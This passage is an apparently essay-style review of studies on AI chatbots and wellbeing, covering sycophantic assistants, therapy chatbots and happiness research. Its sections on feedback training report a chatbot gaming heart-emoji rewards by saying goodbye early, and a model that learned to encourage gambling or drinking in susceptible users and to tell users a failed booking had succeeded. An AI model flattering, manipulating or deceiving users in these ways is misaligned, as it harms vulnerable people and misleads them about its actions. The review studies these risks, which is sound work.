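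In their longest study, 1,364 Americans were assigned to talk to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of an AI twelve times over three weeks, or to no AI at all. The conversations were about everyday problems, chosen so that the user was often considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep. People felt more understood by the sycophantic version than by the others, found it more helpful, and felt better after talking to it. The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. This suggests that people can feel understood by an AI that hasn't got to know them.

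Little of this carried over into the rest of people's lives. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic one had no detectable effect on how well people felt other humans understood them, or on their intellectual humility. People who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others. That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs replication. Even so, anyone judging the sycophantic version by how people felt after each chat would have expected the opposite.

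In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The other 45.4% preferred a neutral or challenging assistant. Under the theorem about causal models, an agent can do without a model if one action is best whatever happens, and flattery is far from meeting that condition. An approval-seeking assistant would win more approval if it could tell who wanted a counterargument. But it might need very little knowledge to find out, since it could offer people three sample replies and see which one they chose.

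### Training a model to earn hearts

Cheng et al. and Ibrahim et al. instructed their models to flatter. A company might get a similar result unintentionally by training a model on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's replies.

Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, and used them to train a small model to predict the probability that a reply would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot not trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rates at which users actually gave them. Han and colleagues then trained new versions to score well on predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and tested these on real users.

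| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts were rare to begin with, the 28% rise amounts to only about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 replies. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, and the most visible change in the chatbot was a more cheerful tone.

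The training relied on a correlation between goodbyes and hearts. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The chatbot trained most heavily for hearts repeatedly said goodbye to users who were still typing, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. If people give hearts for the conversation before the goodbye, saying goodbye sooner wouldn't earn them. Someone who understood why people give hearts would have foreseen this, but the chatbot collected more hearts without that understanding.

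The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. Users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so Han and colleagues had to rely on the separate safety score to keep the model from penalising proper refusals.

### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Users differ in which replies they reward, and a model can learn to exploit those differences in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with language models playing the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations.

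In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or theft. Williams and colleagues set up some users to reward replies that encouraged the habit, and the rest to reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In another setting, where a booking tool kept failing, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

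The simulated users' profiles initially described the susceptible ones as gullible or dependent on the therapist, so the model may have been using prior knowledge about gullible people. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which half the users were susceptible and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. Users who liked red rewarded encouragement, and users who liked blue did not. The model still learned to treat the two groups differently, and it picked up the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model respond more cautiously, which would mean that its prior knowledge of psychology slowed its learning of the harmful behaviour.

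In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. It was less accurate when it had to learn about the user itself, which o3 also had trouble doing in MindGames.

None of this shows how many real people would reward bad advice, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users do so. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because of cost and the ethics of exposing them to such a model. Meta's experiment used ratings from real users, but it compared types of conversation, not types of people. It supports the claim that training on ratings produces shallow tricks, but it doesn't show whether such training would single out vulnerable people.

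### What did trial and error start from?

The training method used by Williams and colleagues contains no psychology. It samples replies from the model, then makes the highly rated ones more likely and the poorly rated ones less likely. But it can only reinforce replies that the model already produces occasionally. A program that chose 50 words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would have one chance in 10²⁰⁰ of writing any particular reply, so it would never write an encouraging message to a gambler. Llama could write one because it had learned from a vast amount of human text what encouragement sounds like and what gamblers want to believe.

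So the optimiser needed very little knowledge, but the system as a whole contained a great deal. As with o3, it is hard to say how much of that knowledge was shallow. The colour experiment shows only that shallow knowledge can be enough to choose whom to encourage. Writing something that a person tempted to steal would welcome may take deeper knowledge.

Llama could use the same knowledge to give good advice. Before this training, it replied appropriately to nearly all the simulated users in the therapy setting, and afterwards it still did so for those who rewarded appropriate replies. It didn't need to know more to reply to either these users or the others. The difference in its replies came from the ratings, which suggests that feedback explains more than knowledge does in this case. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the replies were harmful, which is much easier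 than finding out whether they would have helped anyone stop gambling.

Neither study made much progress with longer-term goals. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harmful behaviour than training on one or two steps. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, but they warn that retention is much harder to predict from a model's replies. A heart is attached to one reply, whereas a user may return a week later because of any of many earlier replies, or because she has a new essay to write.

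## Do conversations with AI improve wellbeing?

To learn whether a conversation with a chatbot improved people's wellbeing, researchers have to ask them again later, whereas a company can count the hearts its chatbot receives on the same day. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, ran a study with this kind of follow-up in the summer of 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports that most people followed GPT-4o's advice about their lives, but two to three weeks later they felt no better than people who had talked to it about their hobbies.

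### Advice about problems and talk about hobbies

The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it. Luettgau and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight versions, participants discussed a personal problem, and in the ninth they discussed a hobby or interest. The eight personal-problem versions differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the participant's background, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

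About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up. The wellbeing score in the table combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work, social life and mood. One unit on this kind of score is usually about one standard deviation.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice v hobby chat | Said they followed the advice (75.6% v 59.5%) | +16 points | 10 to 22 |
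| Personal advice v hobby chat | Wellbeing straight afterwards | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Personal advice v hobby chat | Wellbeing two to three weeks later | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Advice with v without personal information | Said they followed the advice (77.7% v 73.6%) | +4 points | 0.2 to 8 |
| Advice with v without personal information | Wellbeing two to three weeks later | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
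| Advice with personal information v hobby chat | Wellbeing two to three weeks later | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the AI's advice, although the researchers had told everyone to treat it with caution. On its face, this one experiment shows both sides of the asymmetry, since the AI influenced what people did without making their lives better.

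### Nobody went without a chatbot

The comparison is weaker than it looks because every participant talked to GPT-4o. Wellbeing rose temporarily after the hobby chat, but by the follow-up it was roughly back to its starting level in all groups. Both kinds of conversation might have helped people slightly over those weeks, or neither might have, and telling which would have required a group that had no conversation.

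GPT-4o also gave advice in the hobby chats, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and most people in that group said they had acted on one. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 after personal advice and 0.17 after a hobby chat. Luettgau and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, because someone who is ready to make changes may both take advice and feel better anyway.

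But suppose that following advice raises wellbeing by about 0.11, whether the advice is about a personal problem or a hobby. Since 16 more people per 100 followed the personal advice than the hobby advice, the personal-advice group's average would be higher by only 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02. The trial could not have detected such a small difference, so its result is compatible with advice helping the people who follow it.

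Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Some may have exaggerated this to please the researchers, and also exaggerated how well they felt. The trial involved one conversation with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Most participants were not ill, so they had less room to improve than the user with the year-long low mood. An extra filter removed potentially harmful replies, though it found them in only 0.09% of the model's messages.

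The breadth of the wellbeing score also weakens the comparison with persuasion. A persuader in the political trials had to shift one opinion, while advice about asking for a pay rise had to improve a score that also covered sleep and physical symptoms. A persuader who had to shift someone's whole political outlook would probably have done worse too. But Luettgau and colleagues also asked the narrower question of whether the advice people followed had made them feel better, and the answers were no more favourable for personal advice than for hobby advice.

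### What was personal information worth?

If helping someone depends on causes specific to that person, information about them should help an adviser more than it helps a persuader. In the *Levers* trials, such information barely helped the persuader. In the advice trial, it raised later wellbeing by a small but detectable 0.05. Even with this information, the advice helped people no more than a chat about hobbies did. Luettgau and colleagues think the information probably offset some of the harm of dwelling on a problem rather than producing a real improvement.

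The information given to GPT-4o consisted of facts that participants could type into a form. It may have included the fact that someone was sleeping badly but not the reason, so the trial doesn't show how much deep causal understanding would have added.

The result suggests that getting feedback on wellbeing can require fewer people than in the earlier illustration, where detecting an effect of 0.05 took 6,400 people per arm. Luettgau and colleagues detected an effect of that size with roughly 1,000 people in each group, because they measured each person's change from their starting point, and those changes varied much less than people's scores did. They still had to wait at least two weeks for that feedback.

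### A month of conversations

One conversation may be too little to improve wellbeing. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of the open model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version was warm, joked, claimed experiences of its own and seemed invested in the user, while the least was cold and formal. They also randomly varied whether people discussed personal and emotional matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats.

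In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the formal versions more engaging. The relationship-seeking versions also improved mood after each conversation by about 2.5 points more on average, but this advantage faded too.

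Attachment didn't fade, and people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Yet after the month, their emotional health was no better (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval of ±0.05) and their social health was not detectably better (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). A developer who chose the versions people found most engaging on the first day would have chosen ones that made people more attached without measurably benefiting them.

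The relationship-seeking versions seemed much more personalised than the formal ones, even to people whose chatbot had no memory of them. But people felt less understood over time in every condition, whereas those who used Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic AI had come to feel more understood. The two experiments used different models and topics, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

Talking to an AI about personal problems again brought no benefit. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To check whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once. The politics group had improved by 0.09 standard deviations relative to these people, while the group that discussed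 emotional topics was no different from them. People who talk to an AI about their feelings may therefore be no worse off for it, but miss out on something better. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the studies.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, by text or with one of two voices, on open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. At the end, people were very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Like the advice trial, this one had no group that went without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as holidays or the time of year.

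People who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it. This doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, because lonely people may chat more. The randomised comparisons are better evidence, and the differences there were tiny. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than people who could talk about anything, and voice users were a little less lonely than people who typed. These estimates may still be slightly biased, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for time spent chatting, which depended on the version people had.

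### Was the AI trying to improve anyone's wellbeing?

All these comparisons may be unfair to the models meant to help. In the *Levers* trials, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to persuade and, in some versions, picked replies for their predicted effect on the opinion being measured. Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to give advice that was safe, concrete or personal, but they did not tell it to maximise how the person would feel in three weeks, or select its replies by how earlier users had felt after that time. Kirk and colleagues add that developers typically train commercial models on preferences from single interactions, when a warm manner is most appealing.

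If this explains the whole difference, the trials compare a system optimised for its target with one that wasn't, and they provide no evidence about whether manipulating people's mental states takes less knowledge than improving them.

I don't think it can explain the whole difference, because much of the persuasion didn't depend on optimisation.

Models given only the basic instruction to persuade still shifted opinions substantially. The nearest equivalent in the advice trial was the safety instructions, which drew on goal-setting and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change unhelpful habits. Those instructions made no detectable difference to wellbeing, but the comparison is loose because they were meant to keep the advice safe.

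How much could optimisation add? Suppose a developer had a model draft 12 replies and send the one with the best predicted effect on the user's wellbeing in two weeks. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the average gain over sending a random draft is about

1.63 × r × s

where s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects and r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. The 1.63 is how many standard deviations above average the best of 12 random draws tends to be. Say, for illustration, that s is 0.02. A perfect predictor would then gain 0.033 per choice, and a poor one with an r of 0.2 would gain less than 0.007.

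Knowledge of wellbeing helps by raising r, which a developer could do either by understanding people better or by collecting a lot of follow-up data. But s limits the gain. If the choice of reply makes little difference to someone's month, neither understanding nor data will help much.

The features that researchers have varied so far have made little difference to later wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues compared five levels of warmth and found no effect on emotional health. Of the three choices in the advice trial, only access to personal information had a detectable effect on later wellbeing. Optimising these features would therefore do little to improve wellbeing. However, most of them concern an AI's manner or instructions, and a course of treatment changes much more than that.

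### Chatbots built for treatment

An early trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, tested whether a system designed to help does better. Its developers wrote that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms", quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to CTBH's summary, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Some got Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list.

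Therabot's users improved by 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations more than people on a waiting list, according to *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent*, and their symptoms were still lower at eight weeks. These effects are far larger than any in the trials of advice or companionship. Users also spent about six hours each with Therabot, roughly 25 times as long as the median political conversation in the expert persuasion trials.

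Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports a 51% average reduction in symptoms among users with depression. That figure compares users' symptoms before and after they used the chatbot, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem because the study had no comparison group. The researchers followed 299 US adults using a model that the company Slingshot AI had trained for mental health. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations in ten weeks, but the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responding.

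*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* randomly assigned some of 76 patients waiting for talking therapy on Britain's National Health Service to use a chatbot called Wysa. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. Without the comparison group, the change would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. Thirty patients dropped out, so the trial can't rule out a real benefit.

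The largest of these trials, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), had 995 distressed Israeli students. It gave a third of them a chatbot called Kai for 12 weeks, gave a third group therapy, and put a third on a waiting list. At the end, Kai's users scored about 2 points lower than students on the waiting list on both anxiety and depression, and 9.2 points higher on a wellbeing questionnaire. Post-traumatic stress didn't differ between the groups.

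Kai also outperformed group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. The therapy consisted of 12 weekly sessions with licensed psychologists, each lasting 90 minutes according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. But Kai outperformed the waiting list by almost the same margin, 2.15 points, so the group therapy had no detectable effect on anxiety, and beating it is not much of an achievement. Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, according to HCPLive, so an independent replication would be valuable.

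Comparing a treatment with a waiting list generally favors the treatment. People know whether they have the chatbot, and those who do may expect to improve and answer accordingly. Symptom questionnaires are a proxy for wellbeing, and a chatbot that asks people every day how they feel could change their answers as well as their wellbeing.

### Does the relief last?

Several meta-analyses combine trials of mental health chatbots. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) covers 29 trials of CBT chatbots, both AI systems and fixed scripts. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* covers only AI systems, and *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports an earlier estimate from 18 trials. The table shows the difference between the chatbot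 and comparison groups in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the chatbot groups had fewer symptoms.

| Trials combined | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| CBT chatbots, end of treatment | −0.55 | −0.26 |
| CBT chatbots, latest follow-up | −0.32 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| AI-based CBT chatbots only, end of treatment | −0.40 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Earlier estimate from 18 trials | −0.26 | −0.19 |

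The estimates for depression differ by a factor of two. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that reviews have often mixed different treatments, age groups and comparisons. This may be one reason the estimates differ. Gong and colleagues rate the certainty of their evidence as low, and as very low for anxiety at follow-up.

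Relief from depression doesn't seem to fade faster than persuasion does. At follow-ups of one to six months, the effect on depression was 58% as large as at the end of treatment. Political persuasion in the *Levers* trials kept about 40% of its effect after a month. The comparison is rough, since only nine trials measured depression later and they may not be typical of the rest. Some benefits do fade quickly. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, depression fell by 0.26 standard deviations after ten days with a chatbot but had returned to its original level a month later.

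So systems built for treatment close much of the gap for people with depression, at least when compared with a waiting list, though they take more hours. The evidence is weaker for anxiety, and most of these trials provide little information about how well people's lives went apart from their symptoms.

### ChatGPT and fixed scripts

It is less clear whether these systems worked because they were built for treatment. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. They asked the ChatGPT group to talk to it three times a week about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Compared with no treatment, depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations with the app and 0.44 with ChatGPT.

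Neither chatbot significantly improved general wellbeing, or depression as measured by a second questionnaire. The trial was also too small to show that the two chatbots were equally good. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between them would take about 400 people in each group, but Kuta and colleagues had 44 and 60.

Still, ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with the advice trial, in which a similar model had no detectable benefit for people who brought it their problems. Kuta and colleagues' participants had up to nine conversations instead of one, and the researchers compared them with people who had none. If Luettgau and colleagues had included a group without a chatbot, they might have found that both the advice and the hobby chats helped.

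The main advantage of a purpose-built system may be that people stick with it. *GenAI-DBT* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a pilot with 45 students, compared a chatbot designed to teach mindfulness skills with a general chatbot and a web page. Students kept to the programme in 71% of weeks with the purpose-built chatbot and 42% with the general one, though the sample is too small to rely on. The result was the opposite in Kuta and colleagues' trial, where 62% of the ChatGPT group finished all their sessions, compared with 39% of the therapy app's users.

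Scripted chatbots, which choose each message by prewritten rules or a decision tree, are the strongest challenge to the idea that helping people takes deep understanding. In Gong and colleagues' meta-analysis, they reduced depression by 0.59 standard deviations and AI-based chatbots reduced it by 0.52, which was not a significant difference. A script can't distinguish between a user who feels low because she sleeps four hours a night and one who feels low because she has lost touch with her friends, unless its writer included a question about the cause.

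## Must we understand wellbeing in order to improve it?

A scripted chatbot doesn't understand the person using it, but the person who wrote its script may have understood a lot, and so may the psychologists who developed the treatment it delivers. If lasting improvement takes deep causal understanding, someone who helped create the script or the treatment must have had it. Common sense about happiness is often wrong, which is a reason to think helpers need something better. But several successful treatments came from people whose theories were wrong, or who had no theory.

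### Common sense about happiness

Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert report in *Affective Forecasting* (2005) that people can usually tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. In one of their examples, a university assigned students to dormitories at random. Students expected to be much happier a year later if they got a desirable dormitory than if they got an undesirable one, but after a year the two groups were almost equally happy.

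Wilson and Gilbert explain this partly by attention. A football fan who imagines her team winning doesn't picture the deadlines and car repairs that will also be on her mind that week. The other reason is that people's feelings fade as they make sense of what happened to them. In one experiment, people who failed to get a desirable job were less upset ten minutes later if a single interviewer had turned them down than if a whole team had. They could tell themselves that one interviewer was a fool, but they hadn't expected the number of interviewers to make any difference.

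Making sense of a pleasant event can shorten the pleasure too. Researchers gave students in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Five minutes later, the students were in a better mood if the text on the card made the gift hard to explain. Other people predicted the reverse. An assistant that arranged a nice surprise for a user and then carefully explained it might make the same mistake.

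People also misjudge what others need. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) describes a study in which charity donors guessed how much homeless people valued psychological needs, such as meaning and purpose, and physical needs, such as food. The donors' guesses averaged 6.8 out of 10 for psychological needs and 8.8 for physical ones, while homeless people rated both at about 8.5. In another study, healthy people predicted that their mood would be −0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2 if they needed dialysis for kidney failure. Dialysis patients' mood averaged 0.7, compared with 0.8 for healthy people.

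### How wrong are the predictions?

Some of the error may come from the way psychologists ask the question. In a typical study, they ask people to imagine that their candidate has won an election and to predict how happy they will be in general. After the election, they ask people how happy they are, without mentioning the result. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue in *Accuracy and Artifact* that many people take the first question to mean how they will feel about the result. If so, they predict their feelings about the result but later report their general happiness.

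Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. The table shows how much people overestimated the intensity of their feelings, in standard deviations, depending on what researchers later asked them to report.

| What people reported | Straight after the event | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.37 (not significant) |
| Feelings in general | 0.16 (not significant) | 0.80 |

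The only clear error was in predicting general feelings after a delay, and it shrank when Levine and colleagues clarified the question. They didn't test whether people can predict how long a feeling will last. So people know more about their future feelings than earlier research suggested, but the remaining error is in the prediction that matters most for wellbeing. Someone who moves to a new flat to be happier wants to be happier in general next year, including when she isn't thinking about the flat.

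Knowing someone in the situation is also a fairly easy way to correct some of these errors. The Happier Lives Institute reports that people who had never known a paraplegic guessed that paraplegics were in a good mood 32% of the time, while people with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 53%. The friends and relatives had seen someone cope with paralysis, so they didn't need a theory of how people do it. Research on affective forecasting therefore shows that a helper needs evidence of how people felt afterwards, which takes less knowledge than a causal model.

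### Some changes wear off

Adaptation is the tendency of people's feelings to return towards their earlier level after a change in their lives. The Happier Lives Institute reports that people adapt at least partly to many disabilities but much less to depression or chronic pain. It suggests this is because mood disorders occupy people's minds more than many disabilities do. When researchers asked people to compare paraplegia with depression, most thought that people would adapt more to depression.

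An ostomy is an operation that redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. People whose ostomy was reversible were less satisfied with their lives than people whose ostomy was permanent. The Happier Lives Institute attributes this to people adapting better to what they can't change. But surgeons don't decide at random who gets a permanent ostomy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

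Adaptation is a better argument for deep understanding than misprediction. If we know only which changes made people happier in the first month, we can't tell which will still matter in the twelfth. Suppose the user with the year-long low mood could either move somewhere sunnier or get treatment for a bad back, and both would cheer her up at first. If adaptation depends on attention, she would probably stop noticing the weather, but untreated pain would keep bothering her every day. In one study, people in California and the American Midwest reported almost the same satisfaction with life, although both groups expected Californians to be happier.

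A helper with no theory could reach the same conclusion by following enough people for a year. A correct theory would let the helper reach it sooner and also predict the effects of untested changes.

### Does the same treatment affect people differently?

A helper would need to know much more about each person if the same treatment cured one and did nothing for another. Different outcomes among people who get the same treatment are weaker evidence of this than they seem. Suppose 50 of every 100 people recover on a drug and 35 of every 100 recover on a placebo. The drug may have caused as few as 15 of the 50 recoveries, and nobody can tell which 15 by looking at who recovered.

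If a drug helped some people greatly and others not at all, we would usually expect final scores to vary more in the drug group than in the placebo group. Martin Plöderl and Michael Hengartner found in 2019 that, for antidepressants, scores varied about equally in both groups. Equal variation doesn't rule out differences in response, but it does mean that people who want to match patients to drugs have less evidence to work with than the variety of outcomes suggests.

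There is better evidence that people differ in how they misjudge their feelings. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study in Canada in which students of European descent overestimated how intense their future emotions would be, while Asian students didn't. The researchers attributed this to the Asian students thinking more about the whole situation and less about a single event. A helper who corrected every user's predictions by the same amount would therefore make some predictions less accurate.

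### What survives of popular advice

In 2023 the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn reviewed the five ways of becoming happier that the media most often recommended: expressing gratitude, being more sociable, exercising, practising mindfulness or meditation, and spending time in nature. They looked for experiments on people who weren't in treatment, and counted only those that were large enough or preregistered, meaning the researchers had committed to a method and analysis beforehand. Scimex's *Media tips on being happy lack scientific evidence* explains that older practices such as selective reporting could produce many false positives. According to Scientific American, Dunn compared these practices to shooting arrows at a wall and then painting the target around them.

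Only 57 studies met the standard. Dunn told Science News, in *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, that about 95% of the studies on meditation, exercise and nature had been too small. LAist reports that there were 12 large studies of exercise but no preregistered ones. People felt happier after one session, but only when exercise was compared with something boring, and none of these studies showed a long-term gain. Nautilus reports that gratitude and sociability did a little better, though studies that found no effect may have gone unpublished.

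Some researchers thought the standard was too strict. Geoffrey Bird, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, told the Science Media Centre that a lack of preregistration doesn't make a good study bad, and that researchers have ways of combining small studies. Folk and Dunn had concluded that the evidence for the advice was weak, not that the advice doesn't work. Their later review covered other strategies but included only preregistered experiments. It found little support for several popular strategies, such as random acts of kindness, and more for being sociable. The strongest evidence was for giving money to people who have little.

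A large trial from 2024 was more favourable to mindfulness. Alessandro Sparacio and colleagues had 2,239 people at 37 sites do one of four short mindfulness exercises or a comparison activity. All four exercises reduced stress, the best by about half a standard deviation. But the researchers measured stress straight afterwards, so the effect is more like the mood changes psychologists produce with film clips than a lasting improvement in wellbeing.

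These reviews support the view that lasting happiness is hard to produce, since psychologists have run thousands of studies and have few proven methods for it. They are poor evidence that a lack of understanding is the reason. By the earlier formula, a trial would need about 1,600 people per arm to detect a strategy that raised wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations. Most of these studies were so small that researchers could easily have missed a simple method that worked.

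### Drugs found by accident

In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the body caused mania, a state of extreme energy and excitement. To look for it, he injected guinea pigs with urine from manic patients and later with uric acid. He used a lithium salt of the acid because it dissolved well, and he noticed that the animals became calm, though this may have been only because the lithium made them ill. Cade then gave lithium to ten manic patients, who improved, and he published the results in 1949.

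Cade's theory of mania was wrong, but psychiatrists still use lithium for bipolar disorder and still disagree about how it works. They did have to learn to use it safely, which became possible only once they could monitor its level in a patient's blood. Cade's first lithium patient later died of lithium poisoning, and the United States didn't approve the drug until 1970.

Doctors also discovered the first antidepressants by luck. In the early 1950s they noticed that iproniazid, a new drug for tuberculosis, made some patients livelier and more cheerful. The Swiss psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tested another drug, imipramine, on people with schizophrenia before finding that it relieved depression. Theories linking depression to brain chemicals such as serotonin came later, partly from research into what these drugs did, and psychiatrists still dispute them.

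In 2018 Andrea Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, with 116,477 participants. All 21 drugs did better than placebo, by an average of about 0.3 standard deviations, but most trials measured the effect after only about eight weeks.

So doctors have relieved severe mental illness without a correct theory of what causes it. It probably helped that they could see patients improve within weeks. A drug that made contented people slightly more contented over several years would have been much harder to discover by accident.

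### Rival therapies, similar results

Psychotherapists work from different theories. Besides CBT, there is interpersonal therapy, which works on relationships and losses, and behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more of what they find rewarding. In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig proposed that different therapies succeed because of what they have in common.

In 2021, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues compared eight kinds of therapy for depression, using 331 trials with 34,285 patients. The effects ranged from 0.32 to 0.81 standard deviations compared with usual care, and most therapies still had a detectable effect after a year. The only significant difference between therapies was that non-directive supportive counselling, in which the therapist listens and encourages but doesn't teach a technique, did worse than all the others.

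Those who agree with Rosenzweig point to factors that different therapies share, such as a trusting relationship with the therapist, a believable explanation of the problem and the expectation of getting better. Christoph Flückiger and colleagues combined 295 studies in 2018 and found a correlation of 0.28 between the strength of that relationship and the patient's improvement, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

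Critics reply that patients who are already improving may find it easier to get on with their therapist. Equal results also don't prove a shared cause, because two treatments can work equally well through different mechanisms, as two painkillers can. The weaker result for supportive counselling suggests that a good relationship isn't enough. However, researchers often included this counselling as a comparison for a therapy they preferred, and may not have given it a fair chance.

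How much a helper has to know may not depend on who is right. Therapists with conflicting accounts of depression get similar results, so at least some of them are helping people with a theory that is wrong or leaves a lot out. Like the AI persuaders, they may still rely on a great deal of practical knowledge about people that isn't part of any theory.

### A bench outside the clinic

In Zimbabwe, which had ten psychiatrists for 13 million people, a programme called the Friendship Bench trained health workers with no background in therapy to treat depression and anxiety. *Effect of a primary care-based psychological intervention on symptoms* (Chibanda, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested it at 24 clinics in Harare. The counsellors were women who averaged 53 years of age and ten years of schooling. After nine days of training, they followed a detailed script through six sessions on a bench outside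 the clinic.

Following the script, the counsellor asks what problems the client has, helps her choose one, and works out a feasible solution and a plan with her. Three-quarters of the participants listed more than three problems, and the most common were illness, violence or upheaval at home, and lost income. The counsellor doesn't need a theory of why this client is low, because the client supplies the facts about her own life. The script mainly requires the counsellor to ask for those facts, and o3 rarely asked in MindGames.

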